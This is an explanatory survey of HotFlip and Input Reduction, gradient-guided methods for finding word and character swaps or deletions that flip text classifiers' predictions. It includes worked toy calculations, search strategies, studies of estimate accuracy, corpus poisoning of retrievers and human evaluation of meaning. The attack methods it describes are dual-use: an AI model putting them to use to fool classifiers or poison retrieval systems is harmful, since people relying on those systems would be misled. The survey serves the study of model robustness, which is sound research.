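# HotFlip and Input Reduction: word-level adversarial methods for text classifiers and how they are visualised

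## Text classifiers, gradients and adversarial text

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, December 2017) gave a method for finding word swaps that would change a classifier's prediction. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, April 2018) introduced Input Reduction, a method for finding words that can be removed without changing the prediction. The two methods work in much the same way, using the classifier's derivatives to estimate an edit's effect before making the edit.

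### From words to a probability

A neural network computes with numbers, so its first step is to look up a vector for each piece of text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each item in the model's vocabulary has its own row in a table. That row is the token's embedding. The lookup is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by the table, where the one-hot vector has one entry per vocabulary item, 1 for the token present and 0 elsewhere. HotFlip depends on this equivalence because multiplication is differentiable.

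Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a fairly typical classifier of the period to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Its table has a row of 128 numbers for each of 10,000 frequent words, plus one row shared by all other words. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, processes the rows. The classifier averages the network's outputs and turns the average into a score for each label, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model predicts the label with the highest probability. That probability is called the model's confidence, but predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten.

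Training adjusts the table and all the other parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on an example with a known label. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. The loss is 0.087 when that probability is 0.917 and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

The following example uses a classifier small enough to check by hand. Its vocabulary has five words, and each word's embedding has two entries, a sentiment value s and a negation value n.

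| Word | s | n |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.1 | 0 |
| great | 2 | 0 |
| boring | −2 | 0 |
| not | 0 | 1 |

Write S for the sum of the sentiment values in a sentence and N for the sum of the negation values. The score is

z = S(1 − 2N) + 0.3

and the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^−z), which is what the softmax reduces to when there are only two labels. "A great film" has S = 2.1 and N = 0, so it scores 2.4, a probability of 0.917. "A boring film" scores −1.6, or 0.168. A single "not" turns the factor 1 − 2N from 1 into −1 and so reverses the sentiment: "not a great film" scores −1.8, and the classifier predicts "negative" with a confidence of 0.858. The constant 0.3 is a slight lean towards "positive", enough to give a blank review 0.574. (A second "not" makes the factor −3 instead of bringing it back to 1. It is a crude classifier.)

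### What the gradient measures

The input gradient of a token measures how fast the score or the loss changes as the token's embedding changes. It has one entry for each entry of the embedding. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives with respect to the parameters during training, can also compute them with respect to the input. A single backward pass computes the input gradients for every token in the text.

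The toy classifier's gradient can be calculated by hand. The derivative of z is 1 − 2N with respect to a sentiment value and −2S with respect to a negation value, which gives (1, −4.2) for "a great film". Raising any word's sentiment value by 0.01 therefore raises the score by 0.01, while raising its negation value by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.042. All three words share this gradient because the score depends only on the two sums, whereas in a real network each position generally has its own. The gradient describes the model only near one input. In "not a great film", the first entry becomes −1, so a more positive adjective would lower the score.

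Multiplying the gradient by a proposed change Δ gives a first-order estimate, the effect that the change would have if the model behaved linearly near the current input:

f(e + Δ) ≈ f(e) + ∇f(e) · Δ

Removing "great" from "a great film" amounts to replacing (2, 0) with (0, 0) in this classifier. The estimated and true falls in the score are both 2, but the estimated fall in the probability is 0.153 and the true fall is 0.318. The estimate is too low because the logistic curve is nearly flat at 0.917, where its slope is 0.076. Removing "film" is a much smaller step, and the estimated fall in probability of 0.0076 is close to the true fall of 0.0080. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much a large edit changes the probability, but it still ranks "great" above "film", and HotFlip and Input Reduction rely mainly on a correct ranking.

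In real networks, even the ranking can be wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied this linear approximation to sentiment models and tested the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". A simple recurrent network correctly labelled it very negative, but the gradients were large only in the favourable second clause. They suspected that first derivatives are too rough an approximation for a highly nonlinear model.

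The true falls in the toy example, 0.318 for "great", 0.008 for "film" and nothing for "a", are the words' leave-one-out importance. In the notation of Feng and colleagues, the importance of word i is

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

where y is the label that the model originally predicted, f(y | x) its probability on the full text, and x₋ᵢ the text without word i. The catch is the cost. A 300-word review takes 300 extra runs of the model, while the gradient estimate takes one forward and one backward pass whatever the length.

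### Adversarial images

Interest in small harmful edits came from computer vision. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change that would make a network give a correctly classified picture a chosen wrong label, and they found a barely visible one for every picture they tried. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable, but an adversarial change about one-sixteenth as strong reduced it to zero. Some of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

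Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the optimiser with a single gradient. Their fast gradient sign method adds

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

to the image x, where J is the loss. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In their best-known demonstration ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and it changed the label. Tiny steps add up because there are so many of them: in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn. For logistic regression, which has the same form as the toy classifier without its negation factor, the method is exact, and it took the error on telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

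Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. This explanation has held up less well. It predicts that the original and altered images share one linear region, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. The attack still works because a gradient can point towards a damaging change even if the model is not linear all the way there, and HotFlip does not need that linearity either.

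### Why a word cannot be nudged

Applied to the toy classifier, the same trick would lower the sentiment value of "great" slightly, from 2 to 1.9. But none of the five words in the vocabulary has the embedding (1.9, 0), and the nearest other word to "great" is "film", at a distance of 1.9. Unlike a pixel, which can be made slightly darker, a word can only be replaced with another word, and that change is nearly always large for a first-order estimate.

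Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, describe what goes wrong when image attacks are applied directly to text. Attacks on one-hot vectors produce invalid characters or word sequences, and attacks on embeddings produce vectors that match no word. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) calls the fast gradient sign method and its relatives "not useful" for text, which is too strong. Although an attack cannot follow the gradient to a new point, it can use the gradient to compare the points that exist, as HotFlip does with the words of the vocabulary.

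A second difficulty, which better search does not remove, is that any reader can notice a changed word, whereas changes to an image can be too small to see. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that it is also unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences. According to *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), the usual substitute is to require that the meaning stay the same. Without such a rule, changing the output is trivial. Swapping "great" for "boring" lowers the toy classifier's probability from 0.917 to 0.168, but that is the correct response to the new text. Ebrahimi and colleagues likewise note that changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change the label. An adversarial example must produce a wrong or unwarranted output, and in text somebody has to judge whether it does.

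### Early attacks on text, with and without the gradients

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Attacks on text classifiers are older than these terms. Ebrahimi and colleagues trace them to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004 and 2005, one of them by Daniel Lowd, later a co-author of *HotFlip*. Surveys disagree about who first attacked neural text classifiers. Zhang and colleagues credit Robin Jia and Percy Liang, while Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, credit Papernot and colleagues, whose work appeared fifteen months before Jia and Liang's.

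Papernot and colleagues ran a white-box attack on the film-review classifier. For a given word in a review, they computed the gradient and kept only the sign of each of its 128 entries. They then replaced the word with the dictionary word whose difference from the original came closest to that pattern of signs, and repeated this with other words until the label changed. The attack caused the classifier to mislabel all 2,000 reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews of about 71 words. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because the reviews were the classifier's training data and the replacements did not have to preserve meaning or grammar. One result was "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." Keeping only the signs also discards the size of each gradient entry, which HotFlip keeps.

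*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes an attack on question-answering systems that needs no gradients. It leaves the existing text unchanged and adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph in which the system must find its answer. The added sentence resembles the question but does not answer it. Across sixteen published systems, the attack lowered the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the system's answer and the right one, from 75% to 36%. People lost 13 points on the same test, though Jia and Liang attribute much of that to ordinary mistakes, which their procedure exaggerates by picking the worst of several versions. A stronger variant appends gibberish instead and lowered the average for four systems to 7%. It is still black-box, but it needs the system's probabilities as well as its answers, and it can take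 thousands of queries per example.

Their paper also supplied the terms oversensitivity and overstability. Image attacks exploit oversensitivity, where the model reacts to a change that doesn't affect the meaning, while adding a misleading sentence exploits overstability, where the model fails to react to a change that does. HotFlip searches for oversensitivity. Input Reduction finds something closer to overstability, since the prediction stays the same even when words a person would need are removed. HotFlip requires white-box access, whereas Input Reduction uses gradients only to save time and could instead compute leave-one-out importance from output probabilities alone.

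### Deleting words, and rubbish examples

Input Reduction also draws on earlier work on explaining models. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) deleted words from film-review sentences and recorded how the log-probability of the correct label changed. Words such as "wonderful" and "worst" were important. Others, such as "bonehead" in a sentence praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", had negative importance, meaning that the model did better without them. Li et al. then looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction. A long text has too many combinations to try them all, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to choose the deletions, and tested it on hotel reviews. Input Reduction instead removes as many words as it can without changing the prediction.

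The words that remain after these deletions may not deserve any label. In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues called such inputs "rubbish class examples", meaning inputs that a person would assign to none of the classes but a model classifies with high confidence. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it gave some digit a probability above one half 98.35% of the time, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those cases. An ordinary adversarial example has a correct label that the model gets wrong, whereas the error on a rubbish example is being confident in any label at all. Feng and colleagues argue that their reduced inputs are both rubbish examples and adversarial examples, because they are meaningless to people but, unlike random noise, only a few deletions away from a sensible sentence.

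## How HotFlip chooses a word swap

A HotFlip attack starts from a text that the classifier labels correctly and looks for the word swap that would raise the loss most. Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate the effect of every swap from one forward pass and one backward pass. Running the model on every swapped text would be slow even for one sentence, since a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 40,000 words allow about 800,000 swaps.

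### A swap as a vector

Most of their paper concerns models that read characters, and its formulas keep track of each character's place within its word. Choi, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *OutFlip*, write out the simpler version for whole words. A text of n words is a row of n one-hot vectors, and replacing word a with word b at position i changes two numbers in that row. The entry for a falls from 1 to 0, and the entry for b rises from 0 to 1. The swap is therefore a vector too,

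v = (0; …; (0, …, −1, …, 1, …, 0)ᵢ; …; 0)

with −1 in the place for a, +1 in the place for b and 0 everywhere else. Adding v to the old text gives exactly the new text.

It is also possible to add only a fraction of v. A position that is 0.99 "great" and 0.01 "not" is not a word, but the model can still process it, because the embedding lookup is a multiplication and simply blends two rows of the table. The directional derivative of the loss J along v measures how fast the loss starts to rise as the blend shifts from a towards b:

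∇ₓJ · v = ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾

The other terms of the dot product are zero because v is zero there. HotFlip's estimate assumes that the loss keeps rising at this initial rate throughout the swap. HotFlip chooses the position i and new word b with the largest difference. The backward pass computes every partial derivative in the formula, so comparing the swaps takes only subtraction.

### The same estimate from embeddings

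By the chain rule, the partial derivative for word b at position i equals the dot product of b's embedding with the input gradient at that position. The estimate can then do without one-hot vectors:

(e_b − e_a) · ∇J(eᵢ)

Here e_a and e_b are the old and new embeddings, and ∇J(eᵢ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) present this form in their attacks on machine translation systems, in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. Most of the computation is multiplying the whole embedding table by the gradients. They point out that this is no more work than a translation model already does when it scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible output. A sentiment classifier scores only a few labels, so the multiplication adds noticeably to its computation. For 20 positions, 40,000 words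 and embeddings of 300 numbers, it takes 240 million multiplications, which is still far less work than running the model 800,000 times.

The formula has hardly changed since. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a language model's written reasoning to choose token replacements meant to make the text less useful for training a copy of the model. As in the original method, the search compares every token at every position, makes the swap with the highest estimate and repeats.

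Expanding the brackets splits the estimate into one part for the effect of removing the old word and another for the effect of inserting the new one. The removal part uses the dot product of the old word's embedding and its gradient. This dot product is the word's gradient-times-embedding importance, which estimates its leave-one-out importance. HotFlip therefore computes an importance score for every word in the text while choosing a swap. The score is the same for every possible replacement at a given position, so it is needed only for comparing positions.

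### Aiming at a chosen label

The attack described so far is untargeted: it raises the loss on the correct label and accepts whatever wrong label results. The software toolkit in *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019) adds a targeted version, which changes the prediction to a label that the user has picked. The attacker computes the loss as if the wanted label were the correct one, then looks for the swap that would lower this loss the most. Only the label and the sign change:

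minimise (e_b − e_a) · ∇J_target(eᵢ)

With two labels, untargeted and targeted attacks choose the same swap, because making "positive" less likely makes "negative" more likely. They can differ on the news articles that Ebrahimi and colleagues used, which have four labels. An untargeted attack on a "World" story might change the predicted label to "Business" or "Sports", while a targeted attack has to produce the requested label.

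Choi and colleagues also reverse the sign, but they keep the original label. They replace the word that matters most to the classification with a dissimilar word, drawn at random from the 1% of the vocabulary with the lowest derivatives of the loss. They discard the result if the model's label changes. The remaining sentences keep their label without their most important word, which is closer to the aim of Input Reduction than to that of HotFlip. They use these sentences to train dialogue systems to recognise requests the systems cannot handle.

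### The swaps for "a great film"

The toy classifier from the previous section gives "a great film" a score z of 2.4, and the gradient of z is (1, −4.2) at every position. If the correct label is "positive", the gradient of the loss is −0.083 times the gradient of z, so the swap with the largest estimated rise in the loss also has the largest estimated fall in z. The estimates below are for z because it is easier to follow. There are twelve possible swaps, with four alternative words at each of the three positions. These five have the largest estimated falls in z.

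| Swap | New text | Estimated change in z | True change in z | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great → not | a not film | −6.2 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| film → not | a great not | −4.3 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
| a → not | not great film | −4.2 | −4.2 | −1.8 |
| great → boring | a boring film | −4.0 | −4.0 | −1.6 |
| film → boring | a great boring | −2.1 | −2.1 | 0.3 |

For the top swap, the new embedding minus the old one is (0, 1) − (2, 0) = (−2, 1), and its dot product with the gradient is −2 − 4.2 = −6.2. The estimated score after the swap is therefore −3.8. The actual score is 0.2, and the classifier still predicts "positive".

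Each half of the estimate is correct by itself. Deleting "great" lowers the score by 2, and adding "not" to the intact review lowers it by 4.2. But "not" reverses the sentiment of the other words, and without "great" there is almost no sentiment left to reverse. After the deletion, adding "not" lowers the score by only 0.2.

Any of the next three swaps would have changed the label, and the best of the twelve, a → not, is third in the ranking. (None of them makes a convincing adversarial example, because none keeps the meaning of the review.)

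Michel and colleagues found that their attacks worked better when they replaced each entry of the gradient with its sign, even though this discards the entry's size. It also helps in the toy example. The gradient becomes (1, −1), the estimate for great → not shrinks to −3, and great → boring becomes the top swap at −4 and changes the label. Using signs may help by stopping one very large entry from dominating the choice, but an example with a five-word vocabulary is weak evidence for that.

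### Inserting and deleting characters

A character-level attack can also insert or delete a letter. Ebrahimi and colleagues fit both operations into the same formula by treating each as a chain of flips. Their model stores a word in a fixed number of slots, with padding after the last letter. Inserting "!" into "past" to make "pas!t" flips the fourth slot from "t" to "!" and the fifth from padding to "t". Deleting the "o" from "actor" flips the fourth slot from "o" to "r" and the fifth from "r" to padding. The estimate for the whole operation is the sum of the estimates for its flips. For an insertion of character b at slot j of word i, that is

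∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾ + Σ (∂J/∂xᵢₖ⁽ᵇ′⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢₖ⁽ᵃ′⁾)

where the sum runs over the slots k after j, a′ is the character now in slot k, and b′ is the character about to move into it from the slot before.

An edit near the start of a long word needs a longer chain of flips than one near the end, and a sum of many terms can be large merely because there are many of them. To make operations comparable, HotFlip divides each operation's vector by its length. The vector for a single flip contains one −1 and one +1, so its length is √2, and the vector for a chain of N flips has length √(2N). An eight-flip insertion therefore needs a total estimate about 2.8 times that of a single flip to rank equally with it. The resulting score is the steepness of the loss in the direction of the edit rather than an estimate of the rise in the loss. It favours simple flips over chains with the same estimated effect.

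On news articles, about 80% of the edits found by the search were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions. Ebrahimi and colleagues used only flips to generate adversarial examples for training, because insertions and deletions take longer to generate by a factor equal to the number of character positions in a word.

### Searching for several swaps

One swap is often too few to change a label. The simplest extension is a greedy search. It makes the swap with the best estimated effect, runs the model on the new text, computes new gradients, and repeats until the label changes or it reaches the limit of r swaps.

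The search needs to recompute the gradients after each swap. Based on the gradients for "a great film", great → boring and a → not should lower the score by 4.0 and 4.2, for a total of 8.2. Either swap alone changes the label, but together they produce "not boring film", which scores 2.2 and is still positive because "not" now reverses an unfavourable word. After great → boring, the recomputed gradient for "a boring film" is (1, 3.8), so the estimate for a → not becomes +3.8, which is exactly its effect. Ebrahimi and colleagues skip this step when they generate examples for adversarial training. They make all r flips at once after a single backward pass, which is faster but makes the attack somewhat weaker.

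Beam search guards against a different mistake, a bad first choice. It keeps the b most promising partial solutions at each step, where b is the beam width, and extends all of them. HotFlip scores a partial solution by adding up the estimates along its path. For three changes c₁, c₂ and c₃, the score is

∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

where x₀ is the original text, x₁ the text after the first change, and x₂ the text after the first two.

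With a beam of two, the search on "a great film" keeps both great → not and film → not. It has to run the model on both texts anyway to get their gradients, and the output shows that film → not has already changed the label. The greedy search keeps only great → not, which doesn't change the label, so it needs a second swap. In "a not film" the gradient is (−1, −0.2), and favourable words now lower the score. The swap a → great has the best estimate, and the result, "great not film", scores −1.8. The greedy search therefore changes the label with two swaps when one was enough.

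Each step of a beam search of width b takes at most b forward and b backward passes, so r swaps take on the order of b·r of each. Measuring the loss of every candidate directly would take on the order of b·r·L·|V| forward passes, where L is the text length and |V| is the vocabulary (or alphabet) size. With a beam width of 10, five swaps, 20 words and a vocabulary of 40,000, HotFlip needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, compared with about 40 million forward passes for direct measurement.

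Whether beam search is worth the extra computation depends on the task. Ebrahimi and colleagues found greedy search less effective than beam search on their news classifier, especially when they counted only confident misclassifications as successes. Michel and colleagues considered greedy search good enough for attacks on translation, citing other work by Ebrahimi.

The most systematic comparison of search strategies is *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020). It uses TextAttack, a library that lets researchers change the search procedure while keeping the permitted swaps the same, to attack an LSTM (a recurrent network) and BERT (a transformer). The tests cover two sets of reviews and a set of sentence pairs for which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. For short inputs and ample time, the paper recommends beam search or particle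 swarm optimisation, which evolves a population of altered texts. Particle swarm's success rate was 1.2 percentage points higher on average than that of beam search with a beam width of eight, but it took about six times as many queries. For long inputs or limited time, the paper recommends a greedy search with a fixed word order, which ranks the words by importance once and replaces them in that order instead of reconsidering every position at each step.

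The difference on long texts is large. When BERT classified Yelp reviews and the attack could use only synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, *Searching for a Search Method* reports these results:

| Search | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Beam of eight | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Ordinary greedy search | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Fixed order, importance by deletion | 54.3% | 238 |
| Fixed order, importance by gradient norm | 53.7% | 94 |
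| Fixed order, random | 53.9% | 118 |

This advice does not apply directly to HotFlip, because the beam search in the benchmark is black-box. It runs the model on every permitted replacement for every word, so the number of runs grows with the square of the text's length. HotFlip gets its estimates for all positions from the same backward pass, which removes most of the reason for avoiding a beam on long texts. The benchmark also found that ordering words by gradient worked no better than ordering them at random, but this result does not test HotFlip's use of gradients. The benchmark's gradient ordering uses the length of a word's gradient to decide which word to replace first, and never uses the gradient to choose the replacement.

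### How accurate the estimate is

A second-order Taylor expansion shows what HotFlip leaves out:

J(e + Δ) = J(e) + ∇J(e) · Δ + ½ ΔᵀH(ξ)Δ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, taken at some point ξ between the old text and the new one. HotFlip keeps the middle term and drops the last. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the same expansion to bound the error of gradient-based importance scores for language models. These scores capture only local linear effects and miss changes caused by curvature. For the toy classifier's score, the dropped term is −2ΔSΔN, where ΔS and ΔN are the changes in total sentiment and total negation. It is zero for great → boring, because the negation doesn't change, and +4 for great → not, the full difference between the estimate of −6.2 and the true value of −2.2.

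The dropped term is quadratic in Δ, so if the curvature stays about the same, swapping in a word twice as far away makes the error roughly four times as large. The estimate is therefore most reliable for words with nearby embeddings. Michel and colleagues tried restricting each replacement to the ten nearest neighbours of the original word, mainly to preserve the meaning but also because the linear assumption is more likely to hold over a short distance.

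HotFlip's estimates can rank swaps correctly and still be far off about how much each swap raises the loss. For the swap film → not, the estimated rise in the toy classifier's loss is 0.36, but the true rise is 1.78, because the loss rises at an increasing rate as the score falls. An attacker therefore has to run the model on the new text to find out whether a swap changes the label.

When a model reads pieces of words, replacing one piece can change how the tokenizer splits the surrounding letters in the finished text. The model may then receive different tokens from the ones the attacker evaluated, so Michel and colleagues joined the altered pieces back into text and split it again before testing it.

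First-order estimates can be quite accurate in transformers for simple changes. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) describes a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, that used eight mathematics problems. The test shrank the model's internal vector for one token at one layer and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. The median fall was within about 10% of the first-order prediction. But that median covers only the places where removing the vector had the largest effects, and the test scaled down an existing vector rather than replacing the token.

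Actual swaps are much harder to predict. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking of replacement tokens with their ranking by true effect in dense retrievers, which are search systems that match queries to passages by comparing vectors. The token ranked first by the gradient was the best replacement 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time, compared with 0.03% for a random guess from the vocabulary of 32,500 tokens. The gradient is therefore a poor way to choose a swap directly but an excellent way to narrow down the candidates.

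Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found a similar mixture in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. They used the same gradient estimate to propose swaps while searching for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of the model. They sampled candidates from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded which ones increased the activation. A token near the top of this list was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, but the largest increases came disproportionately from the top. They also found that the estimate undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

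The natural remedy is to use the gradient to shortlist swaps and then run the model on each one. *White-to-Black* (2019) does this in HotFlip+, a slower variant for attacking a classifier of toxic comments, because HotFlip's estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct". *AutoPrompt* (2020), which searches for prompts that draw knowledge out of language models, does the same. Each AutoPrompt step takes roughly one forward and one backward pass for the ranking, plus one forward pass for each of the k candidates on the shortlist. In the toy example, a shortlist of three would be enough to find the best swap, a → not.

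Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how much checking the candidate swaps adds. They attacked four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5 on Wikipedia passages to make the models worse at predicting the text. Their version of HotFlip picks positions at random, tests the 50 replacements estimated to raise the loss most at each position, and makes the best swap only if it does raise the loss. On the smallest GPT-2, attacking 30% of the tokens raised the average loss from 3.92 to 11.03, while putting random tokens in the same positions raised it to 8.52. The attack also beat random replacement on the other five models, though by less on Qwen2.5-1.5B (9.80 against 8.61).

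Chan and colleagues then varied the length of the shortlist on the smallest model. With one candidate, the attack could only make the swap ranked first by the gradient or leave the token alone, and the loss reached 8.91, barely above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates it reached 11.65. This suggests that most of the attack's advantage came from running the model on the shortlist, although the comparison with random tokens is rough because an attack that rejects unhelpful swaps may have changed fewer tokens than the random control. Each additional candidate raised the loss by about 0.22 at the start and about 0.01 by the end, which is why they settled on 50.

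None of these three studies of swaps tested a text classifier, and their models are small by current standards, so the exact percentages may not apply to text classifiers or larger models. In all three, the gradient was better at producing a shortlist of swaps than at picking the best one. HotFlip's beam search makes some use of this by running the model on every text it keeps, but a beam of ten checks far fewer candidates than a shortlist of 50 at each position.

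The estimate can also be wrong because someone has deliberately altered the model. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) shows how to make a model's gradients largest on chosen tokens. In one sentiment model, these were stop words, such as "the" and "of". HotFlip tried to replace all of them before it reached the words that mattered, so it needed more flips to change the prediction. In another model, the chosen token was the first word of the text, and HotFlip typically wasted one flip on it before continuing as usual.

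## How often HotFlip fools classifiers and whether the meaning survives

Ebrahimi and colleagues could change the predicted label of almost any news article by altering a few characters. When they replaced whole words and tried to keep the meaning, they found only 41 film reviews where the attack worked. Both experiments date from 2017, before transformers became the usual choice for text classification, so the success rates are mostly of historical interest. The gap between the two rates still matters because much of it comes from the rules about which edits were allowed.

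### Character edits in news articles

The main experiment used AG's News, a dataset of 120,000 training and 7,600 test articles in four equal classes (World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology). The classifier was a CharCNN-LSTM, in which convolutional layers build a vector for each word from its letters and an LSTM reads the word vectors in order. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a tenth of the test set using beam search with a width of 10. The search could change at most 10% of an article's characters and could not turn a word into another word from the vocabulary, since that would be more likely to change the meaning.

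An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong label with at least a set confidence. With that threshold at 0.9, beam search still succeeded on more than 90% of the articles. At 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, about one in 24. For some articles a single character was enough. In a sentence about the hundredth birthday of the Soweto township, changing "a mood of optimism" to "a mooP of optimism" moved the prediction from "World" at 57% to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. A black-box attack that tried random character changes was much less effective.

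Character-level models are fragile partly because they compute a new vector for any string of letters, so a misspelling can end up close to an unrelated word. The nearest neighbours of "loral", a one-letter change to "local", included "moral" and "coral", but "local" was not among the closest five. A word-level model treats every misspelling as the same unknown word.

To test whether the edits also fooled people, Ebrahimi and colleagues took 600 articles that the classifier had labelled correctly and altered half of them until it mislabelled them. At least three crowd workers labelled each article. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on clean text and 85.71% on altered text, so the edits hardly affected how well people identified an article's topic. The test is fairly easy, since a reader can miss several words of a business story and still recognise it as one. It also doesn't measure whether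 readers noticed the edits, most of which a spell-checker would flag. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) excludes character-level attacks because people spot them easily and spelling tools can reverse them.

### Word swaps in film reviews

Readers can usually recover a misspelt word from its remaining letters, but they can't do this when the whole word has been replaced. Choosing replacements by gradient makes the problem worse because, without constraints, the swaps with the largest estimated effect on a sentiment classifier tend to bring in words of the opposite sentiment. Such swaps, like great → boring in the toy example, ought to change the label.

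Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a word swap only if it met three conditions:

- The embeddings of the two words have a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.)
- Both words are the same part of speech.
- The old word is not a stop word such as "the", and the new word is not another form of the old one, such as "films" for "film".

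These conditions would rule out all twelve swaps for "a great film". "Great" and "film" have a cosine similarity of 1 in the toy embeddings, because cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, but "great" is an adjective and "film" is a noun. "Boring" is also an adjective, but its similarity to "great" is −1.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional network designed by Yoon Kim and trained to label sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. With the constraints in place, they could create only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. One example replaces "good" with "terrific" in the sentence "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The review is still clearly negative, since it praises only the title, but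 the stronger word appears to have led the classifier to label it positive.

Another published swap, however, produces a sentence that is barely English. It changes "exudes" to "infuses" in a complaint that an actor "exudes none of the charm" that might hold an audience. Ebrahimi and colleagues had people check only the character edits, so there are no human ratings for the 41 word swaps.

The 2% figure also depends heavily on the constraints, so it isn't a reliable measure of the classifier's robustness. A looser similarity threshold would have produced more successes, some of them invalid. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples are too rare to be much of a threat to word-level models. Within two years, other researchers reported success rates above 80% with word swaps.

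### The dispute over meaning

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, and claimed that it preserved the meaning, the grammar and the label a person would give. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an earlier black-box attack that uses a genetic algorithm, and reports that people still classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals.

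Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, checked TextFooler and the genetic attack on film and business reviews. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They thought that asking whether two texts were "similar", as earlier studies had, was a mistake because people will say yes if only a few words differ in a long text. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). An automatic grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

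Some attacks clearly change the meaning of the text. TextFooler changed one review's description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label then changed from positive to negative, which seems reasonable for the new text.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between embeddings of whole sentences, and added the grammar checker. The new version satisfied the human judges but rarely fooled BERT.

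| Dataset | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict | Attack success, original | Attack success, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

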